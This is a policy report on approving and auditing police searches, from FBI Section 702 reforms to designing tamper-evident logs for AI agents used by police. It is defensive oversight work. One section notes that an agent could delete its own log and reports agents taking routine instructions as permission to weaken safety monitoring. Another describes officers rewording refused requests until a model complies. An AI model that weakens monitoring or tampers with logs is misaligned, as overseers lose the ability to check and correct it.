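From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who checked the FBI's searches found a growing number that broke the rules, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. In 2020 and 2021, the FBI improperly searched for information on people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January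 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

Staff misunderstood the rules, but the design of the FBI's systems also contributed to the problem. Every search included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. A "batch job" tool, which was used for the donor searches, also let users run many searches on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

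The FBI tightened its rules in stages:

| Date | New rule | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Users give a reason before seeing results about Americans, and may pick it from a menu | Reviewers couldn't tell why staff had searched |
| June to August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in | Accidental searches |
| June 2021 | A lawyer approves batches of 100 or more searches | Mass errors |
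| Autumn 2021 | Users write the reason in their own words | The court doubted that a menu choice explained anything |
| March 2022 | The deputy director and a senior lawyer approve searches about politicians and journalists | Searches on members of Congress and other officials |
| September 2023 | A lawyer approves every batch, and users write the reason before searching | Some users had found ways to see results without giving a reason |
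| April 2024 | A lawyer approves every search for an American, except when life is in danger | Congress wanted stricter control |

Congress imposed the last rule in a law that also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The law allowed supervisors as well as lawyers to approve searches, but the FBI has so far let only lawyers do so.

### The fall in searches and errors

The annual counts come from ODNI (2026) and earlier reports by the same office, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Each year runs from December to November.

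| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

ODNI describes the latest rise as slight, though it is 34%. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, instead compares 2025 with 2022, which gives a fall of 94%.

The figures count search terms, not people or occasions. If five agents search for the same email address, it counts once, but a person with ten identifiers can count ten times. If one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50. The FBI began removing duplicates with the 2022 figures. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article, gives 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022. The change in method explains only part of that fall, because the counts drop steeply with or without duplicates.

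The error rate also fell. In 2021, about 9.4% of the searches that Justice Department lawyers checked failed the legal standard, compared with 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year after April 2024. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the lawyers checked samples in the earlier years and every search labelled as being about an American in the last one. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), from the digital rights group CDT, estimated that the FBI still made more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022.

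In the year after the new law, the reviewers found 127 violations in 9,089 searches. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user left off a limit on the search, such as a type of case, and only 18 because they lacked enough facts. Most of the 68 therefore went wrong after approval, when someone typed the search. Another 49 searches met the standard but had no lawyer's approval, and 23 of those took place in the first two months.

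The rules on politicians and journalists are harder to judge because the FBI keeps no record of the requests it refuses. Reviewers found no search in this category that failed the legal standard after the new law, but requests could wait weeks or months for the deputy director's decision. Paul Abbate, who was deputy director for most of that year, said he read each request in detail and had declined several. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI start recording refusals, but the FBI rejected this, saying it would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

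### How far the new rules explain the fall

The opt-in rule had the clearest effect, though it isn't a form of approval. Searches fell as soon as it began, and the surveillance court called the rule "the only apparent explanation". The number of searches fell 96% from 2021 to 2022, but 2021 is a misleading starting point because a single investigation into foreign hackers produced most of that year's increase, and those searches would have stopped anyway. Measured from 2020, the fall is 86%.

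Strong evidence also supports batch approval. Batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when lawyers began approving every batch, reviewers have found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard. Staff also run far fewer batches than before, so they have fewer chances to make mistakes. PCLOB, the federal privacy and civil liberties board, found in 2026 that prior approval had helped reduce violations.

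The evidence that requiring approval for every individual search helped is weaker. The error rate had already fallen to about 3% two years before that rule existed. The number of searches dropped by 90% in the year the rule began, but Congress banned most searches for evidence of a crime at the same time. The FBI had also introduced penalties, which some staff called "FISA jail", for careless searches in 2023.

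Some of the searches that staff stopped running may have been useful. FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were avoiding legitimate searches because of the paperwork, the audits or the fear of discipline. None of the users interviewed admitted to doing this, though they had heard of colleagues who did. Neither the FBI nor its overseers have analysed why searches fell. A drop in volume doesn't show whether staff have given up bad searches or good ones, so a police force shouldn't treat it as proof of success.

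The counts are also incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers noticed that a filter in the FBI's main system let users pick out the people who had been in contact with a target. They concluded that each use of the filter was a search, but the system had not recorded these searches or required users to give a reason or get approval. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025, then fixed and restored it.

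A second filter may have had the same fault. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance rules, cites press reports of a classified court opinion from March 2026. According to those reports, the FBI had been using a similar tool outside the rules, and the CIA and the National Security Agency had such tools too. If the reports are right, the 2025 figures are too low.

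The default setting and batch approval did much to end the mass errors. Requiring approval for every search probably helped too, but nobody can say how much.

### Section 702 in 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years, to April 2026. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal that added criminal penalties and required written statements about searches, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress passed only a six-week extension, to 12 June, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported. Congress then let the statute lapse. In mid-July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no hurry to act.

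Collection continued after the statute lapsed. The court authorises it a year at a time, and an authorisation remains valid after a lapse, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The court approves the FBI's search rules in the same package, so they presumably remain in force too. A sunset clause is supposed to force a decision, but under this one collection can continue for up to a year without one.

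The main dispute is whether a judge should approve searches for information about Americans. Guariglia (2026) argued in EFF's *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress should renew Section 702 only with a warrant requirement. CDT had argued in 2023 that internal procedures would never solve the problem. Later error rates count against that view, but the FBI's use of filters supports it, because the FBI's own approvers didn't know about those searches.

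A warrant requirement is also more practical than it used to be. No court could have reviewed three million searches a year, but 7,413 is about 20 a day. Some of those would need a different test, because at least 786 search terms in 2025 were meant mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of foreign hacking. A judge couldn't find probable cause against a victim, but the FBI could often ask for the victim's consent.

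### Cell-site simulators in emergencies

Approval procedures are most likely to fail in an emergency. In February 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General published *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies Governing Use of Cell-Site Simulators*, an audit of how the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigators obtained permission to use the simulators. Police had long hidden these devices from judges under agreements with the FBI.

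Department policy requires a warrant for ordinary use, and both agencies had obtained one in the cases the auditors examined. In an emergency, agents may start without a warrant, but federal law requires a court order within 48 hours, which the agencies did not always get.

The auditors blamed policies that gave too little guidance on working with outside forces. When federal agents bring a simulator to help local police, each side can easily assume that the other has applied for the court order. In one county, a judge reportedly thought the order was unnecessary. The auditors also found that ICE had used the devices without an approved privacy assessment. The published report blacks out the number of cases, so the public can't tell how often the emergency procedure failed.

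A police force's emergency rules should name the person who must apply for approval, even when the tool belongs to another agency.

### Live face recognition under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans police use of live face recognition, with some exceptions. Before each use under an exception, a judge or an independent administrative authority must find, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. The approval must limit the time, the place and the people sought. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, and they may not take a decision that harms a person based only on its output.

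The force must also complete a fundamental rights assessment and register the system in an EU database. It then notifies the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

In an urgent case, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The 24-hour deadline is stricter than the American wiretap rule, which gives police 48 hours to apply.

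Allowing an independent authority, and not only a judge, to approve uses of AI models is useful. Judges in many places can rule only on the kinds of search the law assigns to them, and asking a model to compare public posts may not be one of them. A state or country could have a specialist body review those requests.

The Act's procedure suits cameras better than agents, though. An approver can limit a camera's use to one railway station for six hours. An agent's searches are harder to limit in advance because it moves from one database to another, and each result can suggest a new person to search for.

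### Counting people instead of prompts

One instruction to an agent can set off thousands of queries. If a force requires approval for each prompt, an officer can get all of those queries approved by describing one reasonable-sounding task. If it requires approval for each query, the approver will face thousands of requests and start approving them without reading them. At the FBI, a few approvals already cover many searches. Its lawyers approved 15 batches from December 2024 to May 2025, and batches accounted for 3,486 searches over the full year.

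It makes more sense to count the people affected. The approver then sees the number that matters, and it stays the same whether the officer sends one long prompt or a hundred short ones. The count should follow a few rules:

- It includes everyone whose record the agent opens or compares, even if the agent then discards it.
- A person counts once, however many phone numbers or accounts they have.
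- If the agent can't tell whether two records belong to the same person, they count as two people.
- Requests in the same case add up over 30 days, so an officer can't split 4,000 people into forty groups of 100.

The agent often can't determine the total before it starts. It can first do a trial run that returns only numbers, so the approver can set a ceiling. If the agent reaches the ceiling, it stops and asks for approval to continue. Similarly, OpenAI does not expect a person to decide every action of a military system, but it does expect people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and the area.

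The approver has to be a person. A model could check that a form is complete or estimate how many people a request affects, but if a second model could approve requests, the force could search thousands of people without anyone deciding to.

A search of one person can be worse than a search of a thousand. An officer who uses an agent to gather everything about his former wife, for example, affects only one person, but very badly. The level of approval should therefore depend on how intrusive the search is as well as on how many people it affects.

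### An invented example with 4,000 posters

Suppose someone sets fire to a lorry at a warehouse site, and a witness sees a white van driving away. Local residents oppose the warehouse, and 4,000 accounts have posted on their public campaign page. A detective asks an AI agent to match the account holders to vehicle records and list those who own a white van.

The agent looks for the real name behind each account and finds a likely one for 2,500 of them. Many of the names are common, and the vehicle register returns an average of three people per name, so the agent opens 7,500 vehicle records. Even if every search finds the right poster, about 5,000 of those owners only share a poster's name.

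| What the force counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 1 |
| Queries (4,000 on accounts, 2,500 on the register) | 6,500 |
| People affected (4,000 posters and 5,000 others) | About 9,000 |

If 2% of the owners have a white van, the detective gets a list of 150 people, and about 100 of them have nothing to do with the campaign. The arsonist may not be on the list, since only a guess about motive connects the fire to the page.

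A supervisor who saw only the prompt might well approve it, but one who also saw the figure of 9,000 would probably ask why the search began with people's opinions. The FBI made much the same mistake in its search of 19,000 campaign donors, when it used one justification for a whole list of people who had something political in common.

The detective could start with the van instead. Say the witness remembers part of the number plate, and 40 white vans in the register match it. An officer can compare those vans with footage from cameras near the site. This search affects 40 people, who are selected because they own a vehicle like the one at the scene, not because of their politics.

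### Approval tiers

The following tiers are based on how intrusive a use is and how many people it affects. The cut-offs are a starting point, and a cautious force might set them lower, since the FBI first set its threshold for batches at 100 searches and later removed it.

| What the model will search | Up to 10 people | 11 to 100 people | More than 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material the force lawfully holds for this case | Typed reason | Typed reason | Supervisor |
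| Other records, such as vehicle registers, other case files or public posts | Supervisor | Police lawyer | Judge or independent authority |
| Other people's private messages, location histories or faces, or anyone selected for politics, religion or journalism | Judge or independent authority | Judge or independent authority | Chief officer, then judge or independent authority |

The supervisor should come from outside the investigation. The police need a warrant wherever the law requires one, regardless of the table. Breaking into a device belongs in the bottom row even if it affects only one person. A routine roadside number-plate check doesn't need a less-restricted model, so the table doesn't cover it.

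The detective's first request falls in the bottom right-hand corner, where it would almost certainly fail. The van search needs only a police lawyer's approval. That shouldn't delay the investigation much, since FBI staff generally said their lawyers approved searches promptly. Lawyers at one mid-sized FBI office even approve searches for foreigners, which the rules don't require, and they told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the work was manageable.

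The FBI's mistakes suggest how to build the approval into the software:

- **The system chooses the tier.** FBI staff decide for themselves whether to label a search as being about an American, and in 2021 they mislabelled more than 60,000. One employee did so deliberately to avoid writing a justification. The software can set the tier from the databases involved and the number of people, and ask the officer only about things it can't detect.
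- **The agent runs exactly what the approver saw.** The FBI's approval form is separate from its search system, which left room for the typing errors and missing limits. An agent should take its search terms and limits directly from the approved request.
- **Filters count as searches.** Any function that picks out a person's records needs approval, whatever the software calls it.
- **Approvals expire.** The FBI allows 180 days. For an agent, 30 days is safer because the case may have changed, and an extension should require a new explanation.
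- **Refusals stay on record.** A force that keeps them can find out whether its approvers ever say no, and whether an officer has taken a rejected request to someone else.

Emergency approval should be available only when someone faces immediate danger of death or serious injury. A senior duty officer from outside the investigation can approve the search by phone. The software then automatically sends the request to the person who would normally decide, who has 48 hours to respond. If that person refuses or doesn't respond in time, the agent's access ends and investigators may no longer use the results. The independent reviewer should keep a sealed copy, because deleting everything could destroy evidence that helps a defendant.

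Officers should rarely use the emergency route. Between March 2022 and May 2025, FBI staff ran three batch jobs without prior approval because of an emergency, while lawyers approved 243. If a force declares an emergency every week, either its ordinary approvals are too slow or its officers are using the emergency route to avoid them.

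## What the log must record and who holds it

Approving a search limits an agent only if someone can later compare what the agent did with what the approver agreed to. The audit log makes that comparison possible by automatically recording who used a system, when, for what stated purpose and with what result. Police already have legal duties to keep such logs, but legislators wrote most of these duties for databases in which an officer types a name and gets a record back. They leave out much of what a reviewer needs to know about a model.

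### What existing rules require

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, requires a log whenever an automated system collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases such data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time, and as far as possible who looked at the data and who received it. Police may use the logs only to check that processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data intact and secure, and in criminal proceedings. They must give the logs to the data protection regulator on request. The article sets no retention period.

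British law imposes the same duty. The ICO, the data protection regulator, interprets it as covering any IT database and gives the example of an officer suspected of looking up a neighbour on the Police National Computer. But British police have not had to log a justification since 20 August 2025, the start date given in Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* give two reasons: someone who misuses records is unlikely to write down an honest justification, and the field is technically hard to add to police systems.

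The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer can check a false reason for a search against the case file but has nothing to check if the field is blank. Officers also write honest reasons for improper searches when they don't realise the search is improper, as some did in the logs of Flock, a licence plate reader company. The second reason is reasonable for a thirty-year-old database, but not for an AI system that a force is buying now.

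The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face searches. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. If a search finds nothing, the log need not include the photo, so a reviewer may never learn whom an officer tried and failed to identify.

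Article 19, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system, again only for logs under its control. Other laws can change the period. Neither article specifies who should control the logs, so a developer with zero data retention and a police force that never set up its own log could each say that it had nothing to keep.

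These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed them for police uses, among others. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The rights assessments under Article 27 should follow the same timetable. Public bodies that already have a high-risk system by then must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software.

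American police have more detailed rules. The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2024) requires agencies and contractors that handle criminal justice data from the bureau to log every attempt, successful or not, to sign in, change a password, or open, create, alter or delete a file. They must also log every action taken from an administrator's account and every attempt to read, change or destroy the log itself. Each entry must include what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. For searches of the national criminal history index, they must also record the operator, the person who asked for the search, the agency authorised to receive the result and anyone it was passed on to.

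An agency must keep these records for at least a year "or until" it decides that it no longer needs them. That wording is ambiguous, so a careful agency would keep them until the later date. For criminal history searches, a federal regulation sets a firmer minimum of one year, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 901.4 Audits* (2026). The FBI released a new version of its policy in June 2026, but the summary of changes in the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists no changes to what the logs contain or how long agencies keep them.

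### What those rules miss

Suppose a detective tells a model to summarise a complainant's messages and leave out anything that makes her look unreliable. A log that met Article 25 would show that the detective opened the messages at 10:14 for a harassment case. A log that met the FBI's policy would also show that the attempt to open them succeeded. Neither log would have to include the detective's instruction, even though giving it was the misconduct.

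The table compares the rules with six things a reviewer needs to know about a model.

| What a reviewer needs | Article 25 | AI Act, Article 12 | FBI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | No | Only the input to a biometric search that found a match | No |
| The model version | No | Perhaps, if a change counts as a substantial modification | No |
| Which safeguards were off | No | Perhaps, if it creates a risk | Only an administrator's change to the settings |
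| Each tool call | Yes, if it touches personal data | Not specifically | Partly, as access to files |
| The output | No | No | Only whether the action succeeded |
| What the officer did with it | Only disclosure to others | Only who verified a biometric match | Only who received criminal history data |

The FBI's guidance suggests that agencies consider logging search terms and the separate steps of a distributed process, a description that fits an agent's tool calls fairly well. An agency that wanted to log tool calls could cite that passage, but the policy doesn't require agencies to log them.

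### The fields and a sample record

The fields below would fill those gaps. The invented example uses the phone extraction described earlier, in which a specialist laboratory has a warrant and OpenAI's written agreement.

| Field | Why a reviewer needs it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | To find gaps and put events in order | 212; 9 November 2026, 10:42:07 |
| User and device | To tie the request to one person | Examiner J. Tan, workstation 3 |
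| Case and item | To check that the work belongs to a real case | Robbery 26/4471, exhibit JT/4, one phone |
| Authority | To look up the limits | Warrant W-1893: this phone only, messages from 1 to 14 October; expires 30 November |
| Reason, in the user's words | To compare with the case file | "Our usual kit failed on 6 November. The messages may show who planned the robbery." |
| Model and software version | To repeat the test or trace a fault | GPT-5.6 Cyber; laboratory software 3.2 |
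| Safeguards in force | To see what the model would normally have refused | Daybreak Red; refusals reduced; usage policy unchanged |
| Developer's request ID | To match the entry with the developer's records | Stored, one for each request |
| Prompt and files | To see what the user asked for | Asks for a way past the lock screen; full text in sealed store |
| Tool calls | To see what the agent actually did | 14: 13 on a test phone, 1 on the exhibit |
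| Output, including refusals | To see what the user was told | One working method, two refusals; full text in sealed store |
| People affected | To compare with the approved ceiling | 1, the owner; others count once someone reads the messages |
| What the user did next | To connect the output to a decision | Opened the phone once; copied messages within the warrant's dates; locked the method in the laboratory safe |

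The user's next step comes after the model's answer, so the software should record it as a new entry linked to the first. No one should be able to go back and complete an old entry. Reading the messages is a separate task and needs its own record.

For each request, the log needs to record the safeguard setting that actually applied, the model, and the version of the software that called it. According to OpenAI, software that calls its models can ask for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or standard safeguards for each request. Older models default to the highest tier available, so a log that copied only what the software asked for could leave the safeguards field blank for a request that ran with reduced refusals. The model matters because Blue has no effect on the newest models, and the software version matters because some older versions of OpenAI's coding tool keep their earlier behaviour.

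The log should also record refusals. If an officer keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model complies on the ninth attempt, a reviewer learns more from the first eight attempts than from the last.

### Keeping the first draft

Software that drafts police reports has already caused a dispute over logging the model's output. Some products work from facts the officer types or speaks, and others from body camera recordings. The officer then corrects the draft and signs it. Without a saved first draft, nobody can later tell which sentences came from the model.

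The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing planted errors and asked them to make corrections. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and knew it was an exercise, so officers may check real reports more carefully. In a separate test, the researchers told the AI software only that an assault victim had not been taken to a medical facility, and it wrote that the victim had refused to go.

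If a knife like that appeared in a real report, the first draft would show whether the model invented it or the officer added it, which are very different problems for a court.

Axon designed its report-writing product, Draft One, not to keep the first draft. In July 2025, EFF published an explanation from an Axon product manager, who had said that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, and that customers would not have to worry about extra copies. The first reason is a poor argument for discarding the draft, because keeping it creates that problem only if the defence has a right to see it. The second has more merit, since every extra copy of a report about a victim must also be protected.

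A lawyer can question an officer about how he wrote a report but can't usefully question the model. That is a reason to save the model's drafts, even though police can also point out that officers have never had to save their own rough drafts.

California's SB 524, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the final version, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. The law also covers telling readers that AI helped write the report. A California agency that uses Draft One therefore needs a way to save the draft, either in Axon's system or its own.

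SB 524 is a good minimum for reports, and storing a few pages of text costs almost nothing. But it doesn't require a record of the prompt, the model version or the safeguards in force. It also applies only to official reports, so it doesn't cover a list of suspects that a detective gets from a model and never puts in a report.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A complete log is of little use if an officer whose misconduct it records, or a colleague in the IT department, can edit it unnoticed. A tamper-evident log lets a reviewer detect edits, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but the string changes if even a comma in the text does. In practice, nobody can construct a second text that produces the same string.

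The log works as follows:

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It puts that hash into the second entry, then calculates the hash of the whole second entry.
3. It continues in the same way, so each entry carries the hash of the one before.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the police force.
5. To check the log, a reviewer recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the ones held outside.

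In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where eₙ is the text of entry n, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting hash. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the log has 900 entries and someone changes the warrant number in entry 212. The hash of entry 212 changes, but entry 213 still contains the old one, and the reviewer sees the mismatch. A more capable intruder could recalculate the hashes from entry 212 to entry 900 in less than a second. The chain would then be internally consistent, but its last hash would no longer match the copy held outside.

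A force must therefore not leave out step 4. The step also takes little effort, because the hash reveals nothing about the case and the software could email it to the city auditor. Entries written since the last email can still be altered, which is a reason to send hashes often.

A supplier may not mention the method's limits. It shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true, because an officer can lie about the reason or use a colleague's login. It also can't reveal use that was never logged. Hashing the FBI's logs, for example, would not have exposed any of the searches that the bureau's contact filter failed to record. A detective who uses an open-weight model on his own laptop also leaves no log entry.

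Comparing separate logs can reveal some of this missing use. If the vehicle register recorded 40 lookups from the agent's account and the agent's log contains 38, someone has to explain the other two. The log can be checked against the developer's count of requests in a similar way. The FBI already requires agencies to compare audit records across their systems, so American forces should have some practice at this. None of these comparisons will detect use of the laptop unless the officer connects it to a police database.

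### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that can write files and run code may also be able to change its own log. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent told to free up disk space could delete the log because it is the largest file. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

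The log should therefore come from a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. Every request to a database passes through that program, which records the request before sending it on. The agent has no password for the log and no tool that can reach it. This also means the log contains what the agent did rather than the agent's description of it, which may be wrong.

The same separation should apply to people. The FBI's policy lets only audit staff, security and privacy staff, and system administrators manage the logging, and it warns that privileged users who are under audit may interfere with the records. In a small force, one administrator may run the whole system and also use it on cases, which makes the copy of the hashes held outside more important.

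A police force also has to decide what happens when logging fails. The FBI's policy requires an agency to alert the right staff within an hour and then restart logging. That delay is fine for a records clerk, but an AI agent can run thousands of queries in an hour. The AI agent should stop as soon as logging fails, unless a life is in danger, in which case an officer should keep notes by hand.

### Who should hold the log

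Police forces usually hold their own logs. The developer or an independent body could hold them instead, and each choice has a serious drawback.

| Holder | Secrecy | Independence | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police force | Best, since the material stays with people who already hold it | Worst, since the people under review control the evidence | Courts, regulators and records requests can reach it directly |
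| The developer | Case details leave the force, and perhaps the country | Separate from the officers, but the force is its customer | A court may have to compel a company, possibly a foreign one |
| An independent body | One more place to break into, and a tempting one if it serves many forces | Best, if the force can't cut its budget or dismiss its staff | Depends on the law or agreement that sets it up |

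With Daybreak, the developer may or may not hold a copy, because approval doesn't include zero data retention. A customer who wants both has to arrange zero data retention with its OpenAI contact. For GPT-6 Cyber, a project with zero data retention also has to set up Private Safety Processing, so OpenAI apparently wants some safety checks to continue for those projects too.

A police force can have good reasons to want zero data retention, since its prompts may include a rape complainant's messages or an informant's name. But before it asks the developer to stop keeping copies, it should have a working log of its own that someone outside the force has tested.

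OpenAI does not offer to hold the log if nobody else will. Under its principles for national security partnerships, officials with the right authority and expertise should be able to oversee high-risk deployments, with audit logs as an additional measure "where the risk warrants". Police use of a less-restricted model is risky enough to warrant at least a log.

### The inspection of Paragon's logs in Italy

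Italy's experience shows what can happen when outsiders inspect logs that a government agency holds. The Israeli company Paragon Solutions sells Graphite, spyware that can get into encrypted smartphones. Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies, AISE and AISI, both used it. Their contract expressly banned them from using it against journalists and human rights activists, according to L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025).

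In early 2025 it emerged that spyware may have targeted several people of those kinds, including Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of the migrant rescue charity Mediterranea Saving Humans. *What is the Paragon case and what is happening* (Amante) reports that the agencies suspended their use of Graphite on 14 February while COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated. According to its own report, the committee held eight hearings, made four inspection visits, including to both agencies, and spent ten meetings discussing the draft (COPASIR, 2025).

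On paper, the Graphite spyware's logging was better than most police systems'. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) summarises the committee's description of the system. Each operator signs in with a username and password, and the system records every operation in both an acquisition log and an audit register. The agencies can't delete the data without the supplier.

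The committee's report confirmed that the agencies had put Casarini under surveillance, along with his charity co-founder Giuseppe Caccia and David Yambio, a spokesman for Refugees in Libya. According to Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*, the report stated unequivocally that Italian intelligence had not targeted Cancellato.

Even if that is right, the logs couldn't show who else might have targeted him, because another customer's use of Graphite would appear only in that customer's logs. They also couldn't settle whether surveillance of the charity's founders broke the contract. A log can establish that an agency targeted a man's phone, but lawyers can still dispute whether it did so because he was an activist. Osservatorio Nessuno also asks whether the committee had simply trusted the software's graphical interface, which shows only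 what its programmers chose to display. An inspector who searches for a phone number and finds nothing has learned little unless he knows that the search covers every record.

Paragon offered to check the logs itself. The agencies refused, calling the proposal "invasive, unverifiable in its scope, results and method", according to the committee's report, as quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore. Paragon then told Haaretz that Italy had turned down a procedure that would have established whether anyone had used Graphite against the journalist. The committee responded by voting to reserve the right to declassify the transcript of its hearing with the company.

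The contract ended on 12 April 2025, but the two sides disagree about why. L'Indipendente, following the committee's report, writes that the government ended it after an outcry in the press. Il Sole 24 Ore attributes the ending to improper use of Graphite against Cancellato, which contradicts the committee's finding that the agencies never targeted him. The public cannot tell which account is right because the agencies still hold the logs.

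An intelligence agency shouldn't let a foreign supplier search its operational records, but a supplier accused of enabling abuse has good reason to want more than the customer's word. The two sides could have avoided their argument over the inspection by agreeing on a procedure in the original contract. That procedure would name an examiner acceptable to both and give the examiner a copy of the raw database, software that neither side wrote, and a set of hashes stored elsewhere from the first day.

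### Dividing the log between holders

A police force can get most of the benefits of all three holders by dividing the log among them. The force keeps the full record, including prompts and outputs. The independent reviewer receives the hashes and entry counts every hour and has a standing right to copy the rest. The developer keeps the request ID, time, model version and safeguard setting for each request, but no content. To hide a search, an officer would then have to alter the force's records and also the reviewer's and developer's, which he can't reach.

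This depends on the developer agreeing to keep that much even when a customer has zero data retention, and the contract should specify that agreement. It also requires an independent reviewer. A police force without one could send its hashes to a court clerk or the city's auditor for now, since holding them takes no expertise, but someone with more expertise will have to do the checking.

The force should keep the log for as long as it keeps the case file, including during any appeal. The AI Act's six-month retention period and the FBI's one-year period could both end before a case comes to trial.

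### The risk of keeping full logs

The best argument against full logs is that they would hold so much sensitive data. A log of every prompt and answer would contain victims' messages, informants' names and, in the phone case, instructions for breaking into a popular handset. It would also be an index of everyone the police are interested in, and may be more convenient than any other record of them. A criminal gang would pay well for it, and a corrupt officer might already have access. The FBI's policy warns that an audit trail can expose personal information, especially if it records inputs, and tells agencies to log the minimum they need.

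Leaving out the prompts and outputs would reduce the risk, but it would also hide the detective's instruction to omit unfavourable messages. It is better to record them and restrict who can read them:

- **Point to evidence instead of copying it.** If the prompt includes 6,000 messages, the log needs only the exhibit number and a hash of the file. A reviewer can open the exhibit and confirm that it is the same file.
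- **Store content apart from the index.** Supervisors can see the times, names and case numbers. The prompts and outputs are encrypted, and opening them takes two people, one of them from outside the force.
- **Log every look at the log.** The FBI's policy already requires this for attempts to access the audit file.
- **Keep exploits out altogether.** The log holds a hash of the method, and the laboratory keeps the method itself in its safe.
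- **Delete content on a fixed date.** The main log contains only the hash of each prompt, so the force can delete the prompt after the last appeal without breaking the chain.

If a prompt is very short, such as a phone number, someone could recover it from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matched. The software should therefore add a long random string to each prompt before hashing it, store that string with the prompt and delete both together.

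A reviewer who can read the log could still leak it. Deleting the log removes that risk, but it may also destroy evidence needed if a wrongful conviction comes to light twenty years later. For serious offences, a force may have to keep the content for as long as anyone convicted remains in prison. For a routine case that ends without a charge, it can delete the prompts much sooner and keep only the index, which records who searched, when and under what authority.

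## Reviewing the logs for misuse

A log deters misuse only if officers expect someone to read it. American police have long received warnings that supervisors may audit their database searches and that they could lose their jobs for misuse. Many have misused the databases anyway, and in several of the best-documented cases nobody was checking their searches.

### Logs that nobody read

Since 2016, California law has required agencies that use automatic licence plate readers to audit them periodically. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) covers the Fresno and Los Angeles police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriff's offices in detail. None of the four had audited its officers' searches.

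The reasons for the missed audits were mundane. Fresno's plate-reader administrator thought another division did them, and the sergeant in charge of that division didn't know about the duty. Marin's administrator didn't know about the law. In Sacramento, one administrator said her predecessor had never mentioned audits, and her successor said he lacked the staff. Los Angeles could get its own search records only by asking a contractor's engineer to extract them.

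A written policy made little difference. In a wider survey by the same auditors, 96% of the 230 departments that used plate readers said they had a policy. Fresno's policy called for regular audits.

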